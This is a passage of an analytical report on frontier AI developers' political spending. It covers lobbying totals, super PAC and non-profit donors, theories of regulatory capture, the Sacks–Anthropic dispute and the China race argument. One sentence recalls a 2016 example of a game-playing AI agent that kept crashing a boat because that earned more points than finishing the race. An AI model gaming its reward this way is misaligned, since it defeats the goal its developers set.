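In mid-2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and $2.1 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to PowerMap (2026). The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2023 spending at $210,000, although Issue One dates the company's first lobbying to March 2024. Anthropic spent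 $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | – |
| Nvidia | – | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
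| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Infobae and, for Meta, from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

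Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on lobbying in its latest quarter as in the first quarter of 2025, and OpenAI nearly three times as much. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, and its spending has hardly changed since. Meta still spends slightly more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

These comparisons are approximate because the companies define lobbying differently. Infobae notes that Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The tax definition also includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public about legislation, but it covers contacts with fewer executive branch officials. Nvidia's $40,000 lead over Anthropic could easily be due to this difference in definitions.

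Totals also vary between analysts. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives about $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter, but the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but that can't be the full explanation, because different definitions don't change the sum of three reported numbers. The organization may have added the income that outside lobbying firms reported from these companies. That would count some money twice, since a company's own total should already include its payments to such firms. The same double counting might explain why Issue One gives Alphabet $5.3 million for the second quarter, well above Google's $3.57 million, unless the difference comes from Alphabet's other subsidiaries.

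Lobbying reports list the issues a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or which side it took. In the second quarter Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, so most of its spending may have had little to do with frontier AI. Anthropic's first-quarter report included its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Nobody can check his claim from spending totals, and the article quoting him notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

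Industries other than software do much of the lobbying on AI. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. Of these, 30% worked for software and services companies, and the rest worked for industries such as health care, finance and defence. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

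Some of this lobbying goes through trade associations. TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice $60,000. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Associations report their total spending but not how much each member contributed, so a company can let an association argue for an unpopular position without doing so under its own name.

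### Lobbying as a share of revenue

At $2.11 million a quarter, Anthropic would spend $8.44 million a year on federal lobbying. Its run rate is at least $65 billion, so the share of revenue is:

$8.44 million / $65 billion = 0.013%

That is 13 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. OpenAI's figure is about 17 cents, based on the $35 billion in revenue it expects in 2026.

Revenue evidently does not limit the leading developers' lobbying budgets. If Anthropic spent ten times as much on lobbying, it would still be spending only 0.13% of its revenue. Revenue does matter for small developers, since a start-up earning $65 million a year would have to spend 13% of its revenue to match Anthropic's current lobbying. But doubling its revenue by releasing early would barely increase a leading developer's ability to pay lobbyists.

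Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder described a similar puzzle about American elections in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). If campaign contributions bought government decisions worth billions, companies should keep giving until the returns fell to the level of other investments. Yet most corporate political action committees (PACs) gave candidates less than the law allowed, and most of the money came from individuals. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most giving is closer to consumption than to investment, because people give to candidates and causes they care about, much as they give to charity. Their evidence predates super PACs, and because it concerns campaign contributions, it applies only loosely to lobbying.

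A company may also hold back from lobbying because its rivals would share the benefit. Suppose a bill would cost each of five developers $200 million, and $10 million of extra lobbying would make it two percentage points less likely to pass. The lobbying would save the five developers an expected $20 million in total, but only $4 million each, so none of them would pay for it alone. A company has more reason to pay when a government decision mainly affects that company. Anthropic, for example, has a good reason to pay for its own lobbyists in its dispute with the Pentagon, because it would receive most of the benefit from a settlement in its favour.

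Hiring more lobbyists might also achieve little, because officials have limited time for meetings. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI already paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. Low spending could therefore mean either that lobbying does not work or that it works so well that a small amount is enough.

### Who pays for Leading the Future

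Gifts to political groups are much larger than lobbying budgets. Super PACs must name their donors, so the sources of most of the money in Leading the Future's main committee are public. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to HR NEWS. Their combined contributions later reached $50 million. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway also contributed, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

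By 14 October 2026 the main committee had received $75.98 million, according to federal records described in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Two venture capitalists and one couple supplied about 99% of it. The committee had passed $47 million to other committees, so adding up the receipts of every committee in the network counts some of the money twice.

*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that in April the network said it had raised more than $140 million in total. At least $64 million of that had still not appeared in the main committee's receipts six months later. Some of it may have gone to the network's non-profit arm, and some may have been pledges, which can fall through. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman has told OpenAI's staff he has no plans to give a second $25 million.

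Outsiders can see who gave this money more easily than what it bought. Leading the Future routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the campaign-finance watchdog's FEC complaint alleging that two of the network's super PACs used shell companies to conceal how they were spending their money.

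### Who pays for Public First

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), both gifts are only for public education and policy work, and the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election. According to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, the group can still run issue advertisements, which discuss a political topic without asking for votes.

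The restriction may matter less than it appears. If Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that instead and move the other donors' $10 million to election work. Anthropic would have kept its promise, but its gift would still have increased the money available for elections.

In September Scripps News reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's true share is probably lower, because the group had already claimed more than $80 million by 30 June, three weeks before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the group had received all of this money, its total passed $100 million in July and Anthropic's share was at most about 40%.

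Other money came from people at Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million, and *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (Hindustan Times) reports that several employees together gave another $2.15 million in a single quarter. The non-profit does not have to name its other donors, so the side that asks AI developers for more transparency also depends partly on money of unknown origin.

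Public First's spending is also hard to verify. NDTV Profit reports the group's own figure of more than $63 million for the midterms, but federal records showed only about $24 million in direct spending by late October. The gap could come from late spending, state races and issue advertising. The group does not always have to report issue advertising as election spending, and Anthropic's gifts could have paid for it.

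### Meta, Musk and unreported support

Meta has created its own political committees, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. It pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them in 2025, according to Issue One (2025). Because the company itself is the donor, this is the clearest case of business income paying for election spending, although Meta earns that income mostly from advertising.

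Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the 2026 elections, far more than any other donor connected to a frontier developer and nearly four times what Leading the Future and Public First together reported spending. Musk has political interests well beyond AI, so most of this can't count as spending on AI policy.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and individuals to super PACs and non-profits before the midterms. It groups the donors together as "Big AI", although Leading the Future and Public First want opposite policies, so only part of the total went toward keeping rules light. The report also describes AI companies' gifts to President Trump's inaugural committee, which could accept gifts of any size and had to report its donors but not how it spent their money.

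Funding for research and advocacy is the hardest to trace. A private foundation must list its grants in a public tax return, but a company that gives directly to a university or think tank does not have to publish the gift, and the recipient usually does not have to name the donor. In May 2026 Wired reported that Leading the Future's non-profit arm was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Companies can also seek goodwill through their products. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, which might bring it later business as well as political support.

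Congress could make some of this public. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports stricter campaign-finance rules, describes a bill, the Disclose Act, that would require every group that spends money on federal campaigns to name its major donors. It points out that the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that also freed companies to spend on elections. A research grant with no connection to a campaign would stay private.

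### Revenue or personal wealth

The largest gifts to the two networks with a named donor came from these people and this company:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | Investors' personal wealth |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Company funds |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Founder's personal wealth |
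| Several Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.15 million | Employees' personal wealth |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Founder's personal wealth |

About two-thirds of the $118 million in the table came from individuals. Anonymous gifts could change that proportion, and adding Meta's committees would raise the companies' share.

A founder can afford such gifts while the company is still losing money, as OpenAI is, because the founder's shares can rise in value long before the company makes a profit. If investors value a developer at $100 billion, a 1% stake is worth $1 billion, and a gift of $25 million would use up 2.5% of it. If the company's value rises to $1 trillion, the same gift would use up only 0.25%. The founder can raise the cash by selling a few shares to other investors.

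Andreessen and Horowitz fit premise 4 less well. Their firm has invested in OpenAI, but both men had already made fortunes from earlier software companies and did not need income from AI to make these gifts. They may be using that wealth to protect their newer investments. Anthropic's $40 million fits the premise better, but it may not have come from revenue. The company has received billions from both customers and investors, and nobody can tell which money paid for a particular gift.

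Personal wealth like this could sustain the loop from racing to lobbying even if premise 3 is false, but it is less dependable than a company budget. Brockman told his staff that politics was "so much of a distraction", and Leading the Future lost the prospect of $25 million, even though OpenAI's revenue was still growing.

### Which companies spend most

Revenue is a poor guide to which developers spend the most on lobbying. Meta and Google earn more than OpenAI and Anthropic and also spend more on lobbying. But Nvidia, whose revenue is several times Anthropic's, spent less on lobbying than Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 and about the same in the third. Revenue also grows much faster than lobbying. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times as high as a year earlier, while its lobbying spending in the first quarter was about four and a half times as high.

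Company age doesn't explain political spending well either. Nvidia was founded in 1993 and had no federal lobbyists until it was almost 30 years old. Anthropic is younger than OpenAI but has outspent it in every quarter of 2026.

The lobbying record best fits the explanation that companies spend more when they are more exposed to government decisions. Nvidia started lobbying around the time the United States began restricting sales of its chips to China. Anthropic's spending reached a new high in early 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, and rose again in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made its models unavailable. OpenAI's latest spending record came in the quarter of the Hugging Face breach. Meta, the biggest spender, faces bills and lawsuits over child safety, and the Data Center Coalition more than tripled its lobbying as data centres became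 controversial.

However, this explanation could be fitted after the fact to almost any large company's spending, since almost all of them face some threat from government. Researchers could test it more fairly by counting the bills and agency decisions that affect each company, then checking whether its lobbying rose in the following quarters. They would have plenty to count, as Congress has at least 99 AI-related bills before it. Exposure to government threats also can't explain all of the growth in Anthropic's lobbying, which had been increasing since 2023, well before the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

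If exposure does drive lobbying, the order of events differs from the one in premise 4. Companies would start spending when a government threatened them, whether or not an early release had made them rich. Regulators would then face the most lobbying when they were about to act, and little before that.

Personal gifts don't closely follow any of these patterns. Musk outspent every other donor connected to a frontier developer, although his AI business has few corporate customers. Andreessen and Horowitz, who don't run a frontier developer, gave twice as much to Leading the Future as OpenAI's president did.

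## What regulatory influence is and how far money buys it

Premise 4 depends on what developers' spending changed, but spending records show only how much they paid. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare the actual rules with the rules that would have existed without the spending, which they can only estimate.

Suppose a company supports ten bills, each with a 70% chance of passing whatever the company does. On average seven will pass, so the company can claim that it gets its way 70% of the time, even though it had no influence. Another company opposes a single bill and lowers its chance of passing from 70% to 60%. The bill will probably still pass, so this company will look weaker than the first even though it had more influence.

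### Activity, access and agreement

Lobbying reports record a company's activity, officials' calendars record its meetings, and comparing the final rule with the company's requests shows whether they agree. But even a company that lobbies actively, meets every important official and gets a rule it likes may have had no effect on that rule.

Agreement between a company and a government is easy to mistake for influence. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission to the White House that March. One was to speed up permits for data centres. An administration that already wanted more data centres could have made the same recommendation without Anthropic's help. Anthropic also said that strict export controls and transparency standards for developers remained crucial next steps,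 so it apparently got less of what it wanted in these areas. Influence is easier to detect where a company and a government start out disagreeing.

Even when an agency cites a public comment, the comment may have had little influence on the rule. Federal agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) describes Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including many they reject, to build a record they can defend in court.

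Influence can also leave no record. If a legislator drops an idea because she expects developers to fight it, there is no bill to vote on and nothing for a lobbyist to report.

### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of why regulation might serve the companies it regulates. He and Claire Friedland had studied electricity regulation and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022). In a 1971 article, he argued that industries acquire regulation from politicians much as they acquire other goods, and that regulators run it "primarily for" the industries' benefit.

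His reasoning depends on who can organise. Suppose a rule takes $10 a year from each of ten million consumers and splits the $100 million equally among five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year and has good reason to fight for the rule, but no consumer will spend much time opposing it to save $10. The companies can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer officials jobs when they leave politics (ProMarket, 2021).

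Frontier AI fits part of this description. It has few developers, each with a lot at stake, and the people a catastrophe would harm are spread across the whole population. But AI also threatens other organised groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the interests that could try to sway a central AI regulator. Developers would then face opponents with their own budgets and lobbyists, rather than the scattered consumers that companies face in Stigler's account.

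Stigler also overstated his claim by presenting capture as the general rule, as a critic in ProMarket points out. Later scholars define capture in different ways. Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call it capture only when industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. By their definition, a developer that talks officials out of an unworkable rule has influenced them without capturing them. A bad rule that officials devise on their own is not capture either.

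### Lobbying as free help

Lobbyists mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) point out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. If they were buying votes, they would be expected to concentrate on undecided legislators. Political action committees also give most to their existing allies, and their typical gift was well under $1,000. Hall and Deardorff cite a careful study by Stratmann in which farm groups appeared to win votes on a 1985 farm bill by giving only $180 more, but they doubt that anyone would sell a vote for so little.

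They propose that lobbyists give like-minded legislators free help. A legislator cares about several issues but has limited staff and time. Lobbyists specialise, so they can supply policy analysis, draft text and news of what other legislators are planning.

Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 20 on AI and 80 on health care. If a lobbyist gives the office 20 hours' worth of finished work on AI, it can move some of its own staff time to health care. If it keeps the same proportions, it ends up with 24 hours of work on AI and 96 on health care, so 16 of the lobbyist's 20 hours have in effect gone to health care instead of AI.

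The lobbyist does better by offering help that the office can use only if it also contributes, such as developing an amendment with a staff member. If each staff hour spent on AI brings an hour of the lobbyist's time, the office might raise its own AI work to 30 hours and cut health care to 70. With the lobbyist's 30 hours, AI would get 60 hours of work, three times as much as before. Hall and Deardorff compare this arrangement to a matching grant.

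When lobbyists help a senator who already agrees with them, her votes do not change, so a researcher who looked only at her votes would conclude that the lobbying had failed. The effect would appear in the amendments she wrote and the colleagues she persuaded. Hall and Deardorff therefore predict that lobbyists will favour their strongest allies, especially committee leaders, who can get more done with the same help.

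This kind of influence doesn't require campaign money. Hall and Deardorff note that legislators regularly give time to think tanks and public interest groups that have no donations to offer and few members to mobilise. They also cite work by Berry suggesting that these groups have an advantage in research because legislators find them credible. A small safety organisation with respected researchers might therefore reach the same legislators as a rich developer, which would weaken premise 5.

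But a richer organisation can pay for more help. *A model of political corruption* (Marginal Revolution, 2011) quotes Matt Yglesias on the conclusion that Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, draws from this theory. Legislators arrive in Washington with several causes, find that only some attract well-funded help, and gradually spend more of their time on those, so money changes what Congress works on without anyone taking a bribe.

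### Governments that depend on companies

A company can also have influence because officials need its investment. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments rely on businesses to invest and create jobs, and that voters punish politicians when businesses don't. Officials therefore consider what large companies want even without being lobbied. A governor who hopes for a $10 billion data centre may avoid a strict AI bill even if no developer has mentioned the bill.

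Governments also depend on companies for knowledge. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more, and that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks. Officials can borrow staff from companies or test products with them, but borrowed staff may remain loyal to their employers, and the companies may get special treatment. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) warns that large technology companies have come to act as "impartial experts" on AI, which could push critics out of government consultations.

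Selling services to a government might give a developer similar leverage, but the developer also comes to depend on the government. Anthropic already supplied the military, but that did not stop the US government, its largest potential customer, from punishing it. Its models were running on classified government networks by October 2025, and four months later the Trump administration blacklisted the company in a dispute over the limits it placed on military uses of them. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told CBS that crossing those "red lines" would be contrary to American values.

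In two further accounts, money and political power reinforce each other. Luigi Zingales, in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), describes a "Medici vicious circle", in which companies use money to get political power and then use that power to make more money. Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, model such a circle and find that it has limits. In their model, a company that completely dominates its market needs little political protection, so it has little reason to reward a politician for it. A self-interested politician therefore gains by preserving some competition.

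The five premises form a similar circle, but developers in premise 4 want light rules, which would also benefit the competitors they are racing. In the model by Callander and colleagues, the leading company instead wants protection from its competitors.

| Source of influence | What a company needs |
|---|---|
| A few organised producers facing scattered consumers | High stakes, the ability to organise, and money for campaigns and lobbying |
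| Free help for allied legislators | Expertise and staff time, which money can extend |
| Officials' need for investment and jobs | Size |
| Officials' need for technical knowledge or services | Expertise, or a product that is hard to replace |
| The circle of money and power | Profits that political decisions can protect |

Early commercial success could bring a developer influence even if it spent nothing on politics, because the company would be bigger and its knowledge harder to do without. Lobbying totals do not measure this influence. But Google was already an enormous employer and investor before it sold a chatbot, so this kind of influence does not have to come from racing.

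### Effects measured in other industries

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed a random sample of 98 issues on which groups lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2002. On about 60% of the issues, policy was the same after four years. Differences in money and other resources between the two sides explained little about which side won. One reason is that rich organisations often oppose each other, and most of them have poorer allies. Another is that existing policy reflects earlier struggles, so the rich may have won the most important ones before the study began.

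The strong tendency for policy to stay the same helps an AI developer that wants to avoid federal regulation, because the developer only has to preserve the present situation. But it hinders a developer that wants Congress to override state laws, because that requires passing a new law.

Lobbying can be profitable even if it seldom changes whether a policy passes. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) compiled data on all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and on the energy industry's lobbying. Companies may choose to lobby on bills that are already likely to pass, so she modeled both their choices and the effects of their lobbying. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet its average return was over 130%.

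Lobbying can have a small effect on a policy's chance of passing and still earn a high return if the policy is worth enough to the company. If a policy is worth $1 billion to a company and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points, the expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130%. Kang's figure is an average, so a company might not earn as much on its next million.

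Small effects could also add up. Suppose 100 AI bills each have a 10% chance of becoming law, and lobbying lowers that chance to 9%. On average one fewer bill passes, and no study of any single bill would show that lobbying was the cause. The lost bill might have been trivial, or it might have prevented a disaster.

The best evidence on access comes from a field experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation randomly chose which offices to tell. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Because the choice was random, the difference must come from the information about donations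 or from chance. But the experiment ended with the meeting, so it cannot show whether donors changed any decision.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with the views of average Americans, affluent Americans and organised interest groups. Affluent people and business groups appeared to have substantial independent effects on policy, and average citizens had almost none.

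Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, objected that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. The rich could still have real influence despite this modest difference, but the data can't show whether they influence politicians or politicians already agree with them. Politicians may do what affluent people want because most politicians are affluent themselves.

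Research on federal agencies is similarly divided. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through public comments, but later studies with more data found that they did. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at most a weak link between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

These studies make a strong case that money buys donors access to policymakers, but a much weaker one that it determines what policymakers then do. Hall and Deardorff's theory would help explain the gap, because it holds that free help mainly changes how hard allies work, while most of these studies measured outcomes.

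### Evidence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society, and asked how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. They distinguish 15 channels of influence. The experts named these six most often, according to Wei and colleagues:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
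| Advocacy: lobbying, meetings and testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research that later reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management: releasing or withholding information selectively | 9 |
| Status: officials deferring to people of high standing | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing journalists | 7 |

Campaign donations were not on this list. The interviews took place before AI companies and investors put large sums into the 2026 elections, so experts might give different answers now.

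Interviews can reveal channels of influence that leave no public record, and officials who attended the meetings may notice things that a spending report omits. But 15 mentions out of 17 shows only that agenda-setting is widely recognised, not how often it works or what the rules would have been without it. The experts also came from outside industry, and academics are well placed to notice companies' influence on academia. Their main worry was that capture would produce weak rules or none, which is the form of capture that premise 4 describes.

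Some scholars fear that companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that only the companies can interpret. Tran and colleagues tested whether this happens by collecting 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, then using language models to extract the sources that each comment cited.

The findings were nearly the reverse of what this theory predicts. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work, either. Across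 all types of organisation, 38 commenters produced 55% of the self-citations.

This is good evidence that companies do not flood the public record with research, but weaker evidence against informational advantages in general. A developer's most valuable knowledge may come from unpublished tests of its own models, which it can describe to an official without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also note industry's large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They did not compare the comments with the resulting policies, so their study does not measure how regulators used the information commenters gave them.

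### Rules that burden rivals

Developers may try to weaken rules, but a company may also welcome a strict rule if it hurts competitors more. Carrigan and Coglianese explain that, in Stigler's theory, companies seek regulation partly to keep new competitors out. If complying with a rule costs $10 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. The large developer still gains if the rule keeps out a competitor that would have taken more than $10 million a year of its profit.

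A rule can favor large companies over small ones and still protect the public. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of American drug regulation, where large companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones. He makes the same point about the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many smaller banks to exit, according to Conversable Economist (2022).

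Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave this pattern its usual name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to help because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Both groups wanted the same law, so its text would not show which group had more influence.

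In AI, a single company could play both parts. Capital Brief reports that Amodei denied wanting to ban open-weight models but called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for a crackdown on distillation. Testing might prevent serious harm, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the crackdown would also protect Anthropic from companies that copy its models cheaply. Amodei was responding to an open letter on open-weight models, whose signatories included the cloud division of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

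It is uncertain how often technology companies lobby for rules that shut out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that they have been remarkably unlikely to do so in recent decades, though large firms have used existing rules to their advantage. Wei and colleagues add that companies sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture for self-interested reasons. For example, a company that wants no regulation can call every proposal a plot by its larger competitors.

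### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, published the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was deeply afraid. He told his audience that they should have policies ready for a public crisis, which gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He wanted the public to force companies like his to publish data about jobs, mental health and the behaviour of their models.

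David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said his company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder.

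Few who joined the argument were neutral. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who ran a competing developer, endorsed Sacks. Nolan (2025) also notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers.

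Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 only because Congress was moving too slowly. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that it had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control as evidence that it would sacrifice money for its principles.

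The exemption is a strong reply to the charge about start-ups. Anthropic's run rate was then about $7 billion, so the law applied to Anthropic and its largest rivals but not to small developers. Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over the other large developers, because SB 53 requires them all to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic was already doing this voluntarily, so it had to change less than any competitor that wasn't. The advantage was probably small, though, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies.

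Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation needs a comparison with what states would have done without the company, which his post didn't offer. Anthropic's support may have helped SB 53 by showing that at least one leading developer could accept it, but state legislators had their own reasons to regulate AI. In his statement, Amodei also mentions the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but with a margin that large, it would almost certainly have failed in the Senate anyway, unless the company had won over many of those senators beforehand.

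Sacks also implied that the fear was insincere or exaggerated. Clark's speech gives some evidence against insincerity. He recalls that in 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI agent that kept crashing a boat in a video game because this earned more points than finishing the race. They saw it as a small example of a serious safety problem. Anthropic was founded about four years later, so its commercial interests cannot have created the concern, though they could still affect how strongly its leaders express it.

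Frightening statements can help a developer. When Clark calls a model powerful and hard to control, he also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. A company with a reputation for care benefits when buyers believe care matters. Premise 2 assumes developers gain by playing down danger, but some may gain by playing it up. If so, a developer's public warnings are weak evidence of how cautiously it will behave.

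## The race as an argument against regulation

Besides warning officials about AI itself, as Clark did, developers can warn that rules on AI would help China. In March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI told it that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times, supporting requests that range from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute describes companies using the same argument against antitrust and privacy rules.

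Many officials use the race as an argument against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could do by removing dangers, so a country should win first and regulate later. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

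### Whether a lead over China lasts

The United States has large advantages that China cannot quickly copy. Abiri cites estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. The United States also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

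They and Abiri reply that AI knowledge spreads much more easily, through publications, leaks and researchers who change jobs. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. In a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

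These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and test scores bunch together as models approach full marks. But at least in public models, Chinese developers have stayed close since then. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was near the frontier in July 2026. The public gap may still understate the American lead, because US companies keep some of their strongest models internal or sell them only to vetted customers.

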